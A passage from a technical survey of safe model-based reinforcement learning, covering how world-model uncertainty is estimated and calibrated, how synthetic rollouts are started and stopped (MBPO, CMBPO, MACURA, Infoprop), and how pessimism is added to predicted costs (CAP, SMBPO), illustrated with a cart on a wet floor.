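A Gaussian process predicts the outcome at a new point from its similarity to recorded points. A single Gaussian process is enough to estimate uncertainty, which rises with distance from the recorded points. An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with one row and one column per transition. For 100,000 transitions, the matrix takes 80 GB in double precision, and ten times as many transitions take about a thousand times as long to process. The uncertainty estimate also depends on an assumed length scale, the distance over which outcomes stay similar. If the length scale is 2 m, the uncertainty of the cart's Gaussian process would still be low half a metre into the wet stretch.

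A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Nobody can calculate the exact distributions for a network of useful size, so variational methods fit simpler ones. These are typically independent normal distributions, one per weight, which double the number of parameters. The developer then draws several sets of weights and measures how much their predictions differ, so a prediction takes about as much computation as it does with an ensemble. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles generally do better than variational methods, and Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the ensemble as a particularly successful choice for world models.

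Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoid extra networks by using a single model and a single critic. Their method works with rewards, but for costs it would estimate the future cost from state $s$ in several ways:

$$\hat V_k(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t c_t+\gamma^k V_c(\hat s_k)\Big],\qquad k=0,1,\dots,n .$$

For $k=0$, the $k$-step estimate is the critic's estimate $V_c(s)$. For $k=5$, the model predicts five steps and their costs, and the critic estimates the rest from the predicted state $\hat s_5$. If the model and critic are both correct, all these estimates are equal, so a nonzero standard deviation across them indicates an error in at least one of the two. A single rollout of $n$ steps provides all the estimates, so computing the standard deviation takes little compute. It is also unaffected by errors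 in parts of the state that have no effect on reward or cost.

Equal estimates do not prove that the model is right. In Dyna-style training, the critic learns largely from the model's own rollouts, which pushes the two towards agreement. If the cart's model wrongly predicts a safe stop, and the critic has learned from such predictions that the future cost is zero, every $\hat V_k$ is zero despite the error. Filos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that the signal is better than an ensemble. For safety, it seems most useful as an extra warning.

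### World models that work on images

If the agent has a camera, the world model's encoder usually compresses each image into a latent state, a short list of numbers. The model then predicts the next latent state rather than the next image. Developers measure disagreement between these latent predictions because synthetic rollouts consist of latent states and the policy acts on them. Latent states also contain far fewer numbers than images. In the experiments in *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), a colour image had about 12,000 numbers, while the ensemble predicted a latent vector of 200.

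Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train an ensemble of $K$ latent predictors and calculate

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\ln\int p(z)^2\,dz ,$$

where $p_k$ is network $k$'s distribution over the next latent state. $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is, and subtracting the average of the individual values removes the spread due to predicted noise. This measure, the Jensen-Rényi divergence, has a closed formula for normal distributions. It can't exceed $\ln K$, or 1.61 for five networks, so once the predictions no longer overlap, it hardly distinguishes a moderate disagreement from a huge one.

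Disagreement between networks also depends on what they learn to predict. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) trains ten networks to imitate the world model's predictions. If they all imitate it well, they agree even where the world model is wrong about the environment. The paper treats disagreement only as a heuristic sign of sparse data.

An encoder can discard the evidence that a situation is new. Suppose the cart has a camera and the wet floor is slightly shinier than the dry one. An encoder trained only on dry floors may map images of both to the same latent state, and the networks' predictions then agree because their input is familiar. Detecting the difference would require checking the image itself, for example by measuring how accurately the model can reconstruct it from the latent state.

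A world model can also wrongly predict a state that resembles its training data. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car, using training data that lack examples of it entering one of the two forbidden zones. When the model simulates driving into that zone, the car suddenly reappears in a safe place. Because the predicted state looks normal, they measure uncertainty for the transition, using the latent state and action that led to it.

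Berger and colleagues found that this drift can make disagreement misleading over long rollouts. They compared 50-step latent rollouts with the true simulator on four simulated tasks. In rollouts that started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high and soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing. Some fall was expected because they had picked the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement. But disagreement also stayed low in rollouts from familiar states while their errors grew. The model also overestimated reward, probably because the familiar states came from a policy that earned a lot of it. A model trained mainly on safe runs could underestimate cost for the same reason.

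A small error in the latent state as a whole can also hide a large error in the part that matters. Vakalis tested how well three versions of one image-based model predicted the effect of an action on a running robot. The predicted change in the whole latent state pointed in nearly the right direction, but the predicted change in the part that encoded speed was almost unrelated to the real change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Five versions of another model did not show such a severe mismatch, so the problem may be specific to some designs.

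### Testing the measure and setting a threshold

To test a measure, a developer can compare it with real errors in four steps.

1. Set aside whole episodes before training. Neighbouring transitions are so similar that a random sample of them would make the test too easy.
2. Start each network from a recorded state, give it the recorded actions, and let it predict 1, 10 and 100 steps.
3. At each of these horizons, calculate the disagreement and the distance between the predicted and recorded states.
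4. Check the ranking with a rank correlation, and the size by counting how many errors are within one and two standard deviations. In a noisy environment, the standard deviation has to include the predicted noise.

In the second step, each network should continue from its own predictions. RWM-U's released code instead feeds the average prediction back to all five networks at every step, so even after 100 steps their disagreement reflects only the latest step. When *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* let each network continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%.

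A single correction factor would not have fixed the original estimate. To bring 68% of errors within one standard deviation, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger over 100 steps and 42 times larger over 368. A separate factor for each horizon, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, brought the share close to 68%. But over 100 steps, only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations instead of 95%, because large errors, which are the most likely to cause an accident, were more common than in a normal distribution.

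Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming a normal distribution. If a developer has one score from each of 99 held-out episodes and accepts a 5% miss rate, meaning that 5% of new scores exceed the threshold, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new episode's score, if it comes from the same distribution, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99, and it is no higher than the threshold if it ranks among the lowest 95. With $n$ scores and a miss rate $\alpha$, the developer uses the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 scores. The 95% coverage is an average over possible sets of held-out episodes, and the true rate for any one set of 99 typically differs from it by about two percentage points.

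The threshold's guarantee depends on how the score is defined. If the score is an episode's largest ratio of real error to disagreement and the threshold is 8, then in 95% of new episodes the error never exceeds eight times the disagreement. In those episodes, a disagreement of 2 cm means an error of at most 16 cm.

Seo and colleagues use the disagreement itself, because they have no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations. They score each episode by a high percentile of its step-by-step uncertainties, since steps within an episode depend on each other. Their threshold limits how often the system rejects familiar transitions, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones. The cart's developer could calibrate such a threshold on 99 dry runs and still accept every prediction for the wet stretch.

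Both guarantees weaken when the policy changes, because new episodes no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration episodes. Suppose the error bound holds for 95.9% of ordinary transitions but only 5% of fast approaches to the edge. If fast approaches make up 1% of the calibration data, the bound holds for 95% of transitions overall. If they make up 30% of transitions under the new policy, it holds for 69%, even with the same model and threshold. Model exploitation makes this worse. New calibration runs with the current policy restore the guarantees until the next update, but do not extend them to simulated states that no real run has reached.

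### Errors that disagreement misses

If the true mean is $m$, the average squared error of the networks' means has two parts:

$$\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e-m)^2=\underbrace{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{(\bar\mu-m)^2}_{\text{shared error}} .$$

Suppose five networks predict that the cart stops within 0.40, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42 m on the wet floor, where it actually needs 1.02 m. Their disagreement, measured as the variance of the predictions, is 0.00004 m², while their shared error, measured as the squared error of the mean prediction, is 0.37 m². Adding more networks of the same kind would not help, because they would learn the same dry-floor friction from the same data.

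Shared errors are a likely reason why disagreement understated the error in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* even for a single step. For networks with shared layers, the mean squared error on held-out data was 7.6 times what their disagreement implied, compared with 2.6 times for separately trained networks, though these figures come from only four stretches of data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that the accuracy of disagreement as a diagnostic depends on the ensemble that training produces.

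Disagreement can also be high where an error is harmless. If the networks differ by 10 cm about the position of a slow cart 5 m from the edge, the cart can still stop safely from every predicted position. A policy that avoids all disagreement would lose reward there without becoming safer. The developer can instead compare predicted costs, by passing each network's predicted next state to the cost critic and measuring how much the results differ. This measure is unreliable where the critic is wrong, which may happen in unfamiliar states.

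Uncertainty measures based only on predicted states can miss errors in the cost predictor. If the cart's cost predictor has learned only from slow approaches to the edge, it can predict zero cost even when all the networks correctly predict that the cart will go over. Zanger and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating costs with a known function of state and action. If the cost has to be learned, the developer can also measure disagreement among several cost predictors, although they can share an error, as the state predictors can.

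A world model can predict rewards or costs accurately and still get the dynamics wrong. Vakalis compared five sizes of a released world model, TD-MPC2, on a running task. All five predicted rewards with little error, but the largest predicted the robot's motion worst, and its reward in the real task collapsed. This result covers only one task and one family of models, but it is a reason to test state predictions and cost predictions separately.

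## Choosing where synthetic rollouts start and stop

A developer who knows where the world model is unreliable still has to decide which of its predictions to train the policy on. This means choosing which states rollouts start from, when they stop, and what share of the training data is real. Stricter choices remove more model error, but they can also remove the examples of later events that the critic needs to recognise a hazard in advance.

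### Short rollouts from real states

Many Dyna-style algorithms build on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019. It keeps one store of real transitions and one of synthetic transitions. Frauenknecht and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, describe how it fills the synthetic store:

1. The algorithm picks a state at random from the real store.
2. The current policy chooses an action in that state.
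3. The algorithm picks one network of the ensemble at random and draws the next state from its prediction.
4. It stores the transition and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the rollout reaches a fixed maximum length.

The maximum rollout length usually increases during training, on the assumption that the model improves at about the same rate everywhere. But it often stays very low. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *When to Trust Your Data* that MBPO's rollouts last a single step in most cases.

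Each rollout starts from a recorded real state, so it begins without error. With a one-step error of 0.01, the chance that it has diverged from the real trajectory is at most 5% after five steps, compared with 63% after 100. Short rollouts can still cover a long task because the recorded states come from every stage of it. The rollouts also show what the current policy would do in those states, whereas most of the real data come from older policies.

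Li and colleagues compared one-step and ten-step rollouts on a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. MBPO needed more real interaction to reach the same reward with ten-step rollouts than with one-step rollouts.

Short rollouts can miss a delayed hazard. Suppose a drone's motor heats by 1 °C per second at full throttle and fails at 100 °C, and the hottest motor in the data reached 80 °C. With ten decisions per second, a five-step rollout lasts half a second and can't get past 80.5 °C. No rollout contains a failure, even if the model predicts the heating exactly, so the critic has no failure cost to pass back to earlier states.

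A rollout starting at 80 °C would need 200 steps to reach a failure. With a one-step error of 0.01, up to 87% of these rollouts could have diverged from the real trajectory by then. The model would also have to predict temperatures that nobody has recorded.

If 0.02% of the recorded states are close to a hazard and rollouts start from randomly chosen recorded states, only about 20 of 100,000 rollouts will start near the hazard. A developer can choose those states more often, provided that the model is accurate around them.

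### Mixing in real data

Zanger and colleagues adjust the share of real data to the model's uncertainty. Their algorithm, CMBPO, measures the mean disagreement $\bar u$ of the synthetic samples and counts real samples as having none. If $\alpha$ is the share of real samples and $d_m$ the limit on mean disagreement, the mix has to satisfy

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar u\le d_m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\ge 1-\frac{d_m}{\bar u}.$$

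If the mean disagreement is 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, real samples must make up at least 60% of the mix. If better data reduce the disagreement to 0.25, the minimum falls to 20%.

A sensible limit is hard to guess because disagreement has no intuitive unit. Zanger and colleagues therefore suggest calculating it from two numbers: the mean disagreement of a first model trained on data from an untrained policy, and a chosen initial share of real data. For example, a mean disagreement of 0.25 and a share of 20% give a limit of 0.2.

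CMBPO also favours starting states from past policies that resemble the current one. The probability of choosing a past policy's trajectory is proportional to $e^{-\beta D}$, where $D$ is the average KL divergence between the current and the past policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. With $\beta=1$ and one trajectory each from three policies with divergences of 0.1, 1 and 3, the trajectories supply 68%, 28% and 4% of the starting states. This keeps the synthetic data close to what the current policy will encounter. In a safety task, it can also discard useful starting points, because an early, poorly trained policy may be the only one that came near the hazard.

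In simulation, CMBPO needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than algorithms without a world model to match their performance. The table gives the total cost each algorithm incurred in training before producing a policy that met the cost limit and earned a set reward.

| Task | CMBPO | Three safe algorithms without a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot keeps away from walls it can knock over | 18,000 | 385,000 to 527,000 |
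| Running robot keeps its distance from a moving object | 58,000 | 100,000 to 515,000 |
| Four-legged robot runs in a circle inside a corridor | 107,000 | 1,548,000 to 2,395,000 |

The total cost fell because the robots practised less, not because each step was safer. During training, CMBPO kept to the cost limit slightly less consistently than the other safe algorithms, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to poor early estimates from short rollouts. The evidence is thin, with four runs of CMBPO and two of each alternative. Preliminary tests on Safety Gym, a benchmark suite for safe reinforcement learning, went badly. The group blames hidden state and strong correlations between state variables.

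A limit on the mean can leave dangerous samples in the batch. Suppose a batch has 600 real samples and 400 synthetic ones whose mean disagreement is 0.5. All 400 could have a disagreement of 0.5, or 380 could have zero and 20 could have 10. Both batches satisfy the limit of 0.2. If those 20 samples are the only ones from the wet stretch in the cart example, they determine most of what the critic learns about it, and 600 real stops on dry floor do little to correct them.

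CMBPO therefore sets a second limit, on the disagreement summed along each rollout, and ends the rollout before the sum exceeds it. In the group's experiments, this stopping rule mattered more than the mixing rule. When rollout lengths followed a preset schedule instead, the critic often deteriorated, temporarily or even permanently. Replacing the adaptive mix with a fixed 3% or 5% of real data had a much less clear effect.

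### Stopping at the edge of the certain region

MACURA, the algorithm in Frauenknecht and colleagues' 2024 paper, calculates the disagreement about the current policy's action at each step of a rollout. If the disagreement is below a threshold $\kappa$, the state is in the certain region, and the algorithm stores the transition and continues. Otherwise it discards the transition and ends the rollout. Rollouts last at most ten steps.

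The threshold adapts to the model. In each round of rollouts, the algorithm computes the 95th percentile of the disagreements at the first step. It averages this value over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a scaling factor to get the threshold. The scaling factor is the only setting the group had to tune for each task.

The rule comes from a bound that depends only on errors inside the certain region. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance between real and predicted next states in that region. For costs, a rollout of $H$ steps that stays inside it satisfies

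$$J_c(\pi,p)\;\le\;J_c(\pi,\hat p)+2\,c_{\max}\,\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,(t+1),$$

where both costs cover only those $H$ steps. Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.01 on dry floor, the error on the wet stretch is 0.5, $\gamma=0.99$ and each step costs at most 1. If ten-step rollouts may enter the wet stretch, the bound allows an error of 52, more than ten steps could ever cost. If they have to stop before it, the bound allows about 1.0. Rollout length still matters inside the region, since 20 steps would allow an error of 3.7.

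The bound strictly requires the real trajectory to stay in the certain region too, but the developer can't observe whether it does. A simulated drone may hover inside the region when a real one would have drifted out. MACURA stops a rollout only when the simulated trajectory leaves the region, so it relies on the real and simulated trajectories staying close together.

On standard simulated robots, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO in most tasks. Both methods train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), and MACURA often ended with more reward than SAC without a world model. Some of the gain came from exploration, since MACURA added random variation to its actions in the real environment in the main comparison and MBPO did not. On a simulated humanoid, MACURA did substantially worse without this variation.

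The adaptive threshold also mattered. On the humanoid task, each of two fixed thresholds made learning unstable at some stage because the policy exploited the model. All these experiments measured reward, not safety failures.

### Infoprop's correction and its two stopping rules

Small errors still add up inside the region where the model is certain, which limits MACURA to short rollouts. Infoprop (Frauenknecht et al., 2025) allows longer ones by removing the networks' disagreement from each prediction and keeping a running total of the information lost to model error. For a single state variable, with network $e$ predicting mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, each step works as follows.

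1. **Fuse the predictions.** The algorithm combines the $E$ networks into one normal distribution, in which networks that predict less noise count for more:

$$\bar\sigma^2=\Big(\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\sigma^2\,\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}.$$

2. **Estimate the epistemic part.** This is the spread of the networks' means around the fused mean, $\sigma_\Delta^2=\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$.

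3. **Draw a state.** The algorithm draws $\hat s$ from one randomly chosen network, as MBPO does. This state's distance from the fused mean is partly noise and partly disagreement.

4. **Correct the state.** The gain $K$ is the estimated share of noise in the total variance. The algorithm moves $\hat s$ towards the fused mean accordingly and then draws the next state $s'$ from a normal distribution around the result:

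$$K=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2},\qquad s'\sim\mathcal N\big(\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\;(1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2\big).$$

The table shows the correction for a fused variance of 0.04 and a drawn state 0.5 above the fused mean.

| Epistemic variance | Gain | Corrected state, above the fused mean | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.032 |

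When disagreement is low, the variation in the drawn state is mostly real noise, so the algorithm keeps most of it. When disagreement is high, the algorithm keeps little and replaces the rest with fresh noise. The variance of the next state is 0.04 in both cases, equal to the estimated noise variance. In the first case, $0.8^2\times0.05=0.032$ comes from the corrected states and 0.008 from the fresh noise. In the second, 0.008 comes from the corrected states and 0.032 from the fresh noise.

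Drawing directly from the fused distribution would give the same variance with less work, but the correction is useful because the remaining variance measures how much information about the real next state the model has lost. Infoprop converts this remaining variance into an entropy in bits, called the information loss. A fourfold increase in the remaining variance, such as from 0.008 to 0.032, adds one bit.

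A rollout stops in either of two cases:

- The loss in one step exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses for one-step predictions on the real data. This rule defines Infoprop's certain region.
- The accumulated loss exceeds 100 times the first percentile. If the model's most certain predictions lose 1 bit, a rollout has a budget of 100 bits and can continue for 50 steps at 2 bits each.

With several state variables, each has its own thresholds, and the rollout stops as soon as one variable exceeds either of them.

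Infoprop assumes that the ensemble is unbiased within the certain region. This assumption fails if the cart's networks all apply dry-floor friction to the wet stretch. If they predict 0.40 to 0.42 m, with a noise standard deviation of 1 cm, the gain is about 0.7 and the remaining standard deviation is about 5 mm, even though the prediction is 61 cm too short. Because the loss is small, neither rule is likely to stop the rollout.

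Removing the disagreement also makes the stopping rules more important. For the drone in a steady, unmeasured current, Infoprop combines the networks' conflicting predictions into a drift of 1.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A simulated drone that starts 1.3 m from the wall hits it in only 0.1% of cases, although a strong current would carry a real one into the wall almost every time. An ordinary rollout would include some strong currents, but with Infoprop, only stopping the rollout keeps the overconfident predictions out of the training data.

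The one-step rule may fail to do this. The remaining variance can never exceed the fused variance, so in the steady current it stays below 0.01 m² however much the networks disagree. In gusty air with a noise variance of 0.25 m², a harmless disagreement of about 10 cm is enough to raise it above 0.01 m². If most of the real data come from gusty air, the threshold may be too high for the remaining variance in the steady current to reach. MACURA's measure separates the two much better because it is far higher in the current than in the gusts. Where noise varies a lot, it therefore seems wise to limit the disagreement directly as well. Tests on the noise-free benchmark simulators are unlikely to reveal this problem with the one-step rule.

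### Results in simulation and on the Mini Wheelbot

Frauenknecht and colleagues ran Infoprop for up to 100 steps on a simulated hopping robot, and the synthetic states stayed close to the distribution of the real ones. MBPO's rollouts spread widely within 11 steps. Across four simulated robots, the full algorithm, Infoprop-Dyna, earned at least as much reward as MACURA and clearly more than MBPO. Its rollouts were substantially longer on three of them.

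But more accurate synthetic data did not always improve training. On the hopping robot, lowering the one-step threshold from the 99th to the 97th percentile gave the most accurate data but made learning unstable. Raising it to the 99.99th percentile made learning more stable. On a simulated humanoid, performance became unstable late in training even though the synthetic data still matched the real data.

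The likely cause is an overfitting critic. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, made learning stable even at the 97th percentile. MACURA also became unstable when its threshold was too strict. A developer who sees unstable training should therefore check the critic before tightening the threshold further.

The best evidence from hardware is the Mini Wheelbot, the unicycle robot that learned to race with 11 minutes of real interaction. In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) trained it with Infoprop-Dyna and no physics simulator. For the first minute of data, a person steered the robot with a joystick while an existing controller kept it balanced. The world model predicted the robot's physical state from a short history of states and actions, and the rest came from the known shape of the track. The reward favoured speed, with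 separate penalties for straying from the centre line and for crashing or leaving the track.

The robot learned to take corners within five minutes of real experience and completed its first lap after six. After 11 minutes it averaged 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for the existing controller, and reached a top speed of 0.97 m/s. It took fast corners with controlled wheel slip, which is hard to reproduce in a conventional simulator.

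This shows that long synthetic rollouts can be accurate enough to train a fast policy for an unstable machine. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run and do not report how often the robot crashed. Crashes also did little harm, since the robot can stand up again from any position, as Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe (2025) explain in *The Mini Wheelbot*. Nobody had designed a controller for this racing task before, so the existing one was a weak baseline. It is also unclear how much of the success was due to Infoprop, because there was no second run with MBPO's rollouts.

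### Removing single transitions

A developer can remove only the unreliable transitions from a rollout instead of ending it. Li and colleagues' data filter calculates the distance from each simulated state to the nearest real state and deletes the transition if the distance is too large. It can keep later transitions in the same rollout.

Deleting a transition from a rollout is less risky when the critic learns from one transition at a time, as it usually does, because a good prediction from a familiar state is useful however the rollout reached that state. If the critic learns from several steps at once, the deletion breaks the sequence it needs.

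The filter doesn't need an ensemble, so it can detect an unfamiliar place even where several networks would agree on the same wrong prediction. If no real cart has been on the wet stretch, a simulated cart in the middle of it is far from every recorded state. But simulated states in the first few centimetres would still pass the filter, and so would states along the whole stretch if the distance threshold were too high. The distance also depends on how the developer weighs a metre of position against a metre per second of speed.

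The filter always lets some errors through. Rollouts start from real states, where the distance is zero, so it keeps every first transition, even if the policy takes an action untried in that state. In one version, the filter removes everything except first transitions at the start of training and gradually relaxes until it removes nothing at the end, because Li and colleagues reason that the model improves over time. This schedule seems backwards for safety, because the policy has had the most opportunity to exploit the model by the end of training.

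With the filter and longer rollouts, MBPO needed less real interaction on three simulated tasks, even with a single network instead of an ensemble. The pole-balancing result comes from ten runs, but the walking and running robot results come from one run each, so they are only suggestive.

### What the critic should assume after a stop

Suppose the cart's networks do disagree about the wet stretch, and every rollout stops there. The model no longer generates false predictions that the cart can brake in time, but training the critic still requires a value for what would have come next.

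MACURA's pseudocode does not record that a rollout ended because of uncertainty. The last stored transition leads to the first uncertain state, where the critic's estimate is largely untrained. Sims and colleagues found the same edge-of-reach problem with short rollouts. Li and colleagues' filter also has this problem, because it can keep a transition into an unfamiliar state and delete the one that leads out.

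The next table shows what different assumptions would mean if one approach in ten enters the wet stretch, a fall has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 0.01. In one case, the policy brakes 0.5 m from the edge and always falls on the wet stretch. In the other, it brakes 1.2 m from the edge and always stops in time.

| | Braking at 0.5 m | Braking at 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| True expected cost | 0.1 | 0 |
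| Predicted cost if the run simply ends at the stop | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted cost with an untrained estimate of 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Predicted cost if every stop counts as a failure | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Treating the stop as a safe ending repeats the original error of making the late-braking policy look safe. Using an untrained estimate near zero has almost the same effect. Counting the stop as a failure correctly rejects the late-braking policy but also rejects the safe one, so the cart would have to avoid the stretch until someone tests it.

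Methods designed for reward can be misleading when applied to cost. In a task with positive rewards, a rollout that ends in an uncertain state earns no further reward, so the policy learns to avoid such states. But the rollout also incurs no further cost, which makes those states look free of cost. A developer who adds a cost critic to such a method therefore has to handle the end of a rollout differently for the two critics.

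The reason a rollout stops also affects whether the critic's estimate at the final state is reliable. If a rollout reaches its maximum length in a familiar state, other rollouts probably start near there, and the critic's estimate is reasonable. The same is true if Infoprop has used up its budget for accumulated loss, since the final state may be well known even though the path was uncertain. Only a stop caused by high uncertainty in a single step suggests that the critic lacks data about what follows. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe Dyna-SAuR, which trains a safety filter to replace actions likely to lead to failure and counts leaving the certain region as a failure.

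Counting such stops as failures can conflict with how MACURA and Infoprop set their thresholds. With a scaling factor of 1 and a stable model, MACURA stops about 5% of rollouts at the first step, however good the model is. If each stop added a cost of 1, the predicted cost would be at least 0.05 for every policy, so no policy could meet a limit of 0.01. Infoprop's one-step rule stops about 1% of predictions on familiar data for each state variable. If the steps were independent, 63% of 100-step rollouts would end for this reason alone.

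Assigning a cost of 0.2 to each stop would lower MACURA's predicted cost to 0.01, but a policy that fails after every stop, with a true cost of 0.05, would also pass. It would work better to add a second, higher threshold. The lower threshold would determine which transitions enter the training data, and the higher one would determine which stops count as failures. The higher threshold would have to be set so that well under 1% of familiar rollouts cross it, to leave room under a cost limit of 0.01.

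## Building caution into predicted costs

Restricting where synthetic rollouts start and stop removes many unreliable predictions, but the remaining ones can still underestimate the cost. A developer can allow for this through pessimism, which means judging a policy by one of the higher costs predicted by models that fit the data. Suppose five such models predict costs of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 31 for the same policy, and the limit is 25. The policy looks safe based on the average prediction of 23, but a pessimistic developer would reject it because one plausible model predicts 31.

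Three algorithms from 2021 and 2022 build caution into predicted costs in different ways. CAP adds a penalty to the predicted cost of every uncertain step, SMBPO treats simulated failures as permanent, and LAMBDA uses the highest cost predicted by any of several sampled models. None had a guarantee covering the version its developers ran on complex tasks. SBSRL, from 2026, requires the policy to meet the cost limit in every sampled model. Its proof covers every policy that acts during training, but only for one type of model.

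### CAP's charge for uncertainty

Ma and colleagues start from the cost lemma, by which the real cost is at most the predicted cost plus a term for model error. CAP adds this term to the cost of each simulated step, so the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $u$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the real and predicted next states, and $\beta$ is the largest possible future cost, $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If this bound holds for every state and action, any policy that meets this stricter constraint in the model also meets the original limit in reality.

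For problems with a small number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, Ma and colleagues give a formula for $u$ that is large enough everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}} ,$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$. The next table works this out for 100 states, 4 actions and a 5% failure probability, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step.

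| Visits to a state-action pair | Error bound $u$ | Amount added to the cost of a step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.14 | 113 |
| 13,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1,300,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.14 after 100 visits contains no information. Reducing the bound to 0.1 everywhere would take about 5 million transitions, spread evenly over the 400 state-action pairs. Even with 1.3 million visits to every pair, the penalties would add 99 to a discounted total that cannot exceed 100. Extending the guarantee to every policy in 30 training rounds raises $u$ by only 15%.

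Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty can leave the constrained problem with no solution. In practice, they use $u=\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ with a much smaller multiplier $\kappa$. For their 64-cell grid world, the formula gives a $\kappa$ of about 8.9, but the fixed values they tested were 0.1 or lower. On continuous tasks without images, they multiply $\kappa$ by the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. This version of CAP would therefore add a larger penalty for familiar gusts than for the unmeasured current.

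### A multiplier that learns from accidents

A fixed multiplier may be too low for one task and too high for another, so CAP adjusts it after each real episode:

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\kappa_t+\alpha\,[\,J_c(\pi_t,p)-d\,]\big).$$

With a cost limit of 25 and a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01, an episode with a cost of 40 raises $\kappa$ by 0.15, and one with a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The developer does not need to know how the penalty relates to the true error, because the real cost shows whether the penalty was large enough.

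However, this correction comes only after the robot has incurred the cost. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01. Each fall raises $\kappa$ by $0.99\alpha$, and each clean run lowers it by $0.01\alpha$, so the multiplier holds steady only if the cart falls about once in 100 runs. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\kappa=1$ at the start, 1,000 clean runs would bring $\kappa$ to zero and remove the penalty, even if all of them were on dry floor.

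Ma and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated running robot, whose cost was its speed, and on a racing game, where the input was an image of the track and each skid had a cost of 1. The cost limit for racing was zero. Training lasted about 100 episodes for the robot and 200 for the car.

| Multiplier | Robot: reward | Robot: final cost (limit 152) | Robot: episodes over the limit | Car: reward | Car: episodes over the limit |
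|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adjusted after each episode | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |

The adjusted multiplier worked well for the running robot, which earned a third more reward than with a fixed multiplier of 1 and exceeded the limit in fewer than two episodes. The rule suits speed because speed rises gradually, which lets the multiplier settle while the robot is still close to the limit. But skids start suddenly, and the car skidded in nearly half of all episodes. FOCOPS, a safe algorithm without a world model, needed five to ten times as many steps to reach similar reward and cost. It exceeded the limit in 203 episodes with the robot and 581 with the car.

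In the grid world, CAP with the adjusted multiplier had no violations in 100 randomly generated worlds and earned almost as much reward as training without a penalty. Fixed multipliers led to between 0.7 and 6 unsafe policies out of 30 and earned less. However, the adjusted multiplier seems to have used each policy's exact expected cost, which a developer could only estimate from many real runs. Ma and colleagues also suggest that the first policy may have broken the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the count of zero violations.

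### SMBPO's permanent failures

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, put safety into the reward instead of a separate cost. Their algorithm, SMBPO, makes unsafe states absorbing in the simulated environment. An agent that enters one stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. The developer has to specify which states are unsafe, and $C$ has to be large enough that no reward earned before the failure makes up for the penalty.

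Calculating $C$ requires a limit on how long an inevitable failure can take to happen. Thomas and colleagues assume that once the agent is in a state where failure is inevitable, like the cart moving too fast to stop before the edge, it fails within $H^*$ steps, whatever it does. For the cart on the wet floor, $H^*$ is about ten steps of 0.1 s, because a cart that is only just too fast to stop takes about a second to reach the edge.

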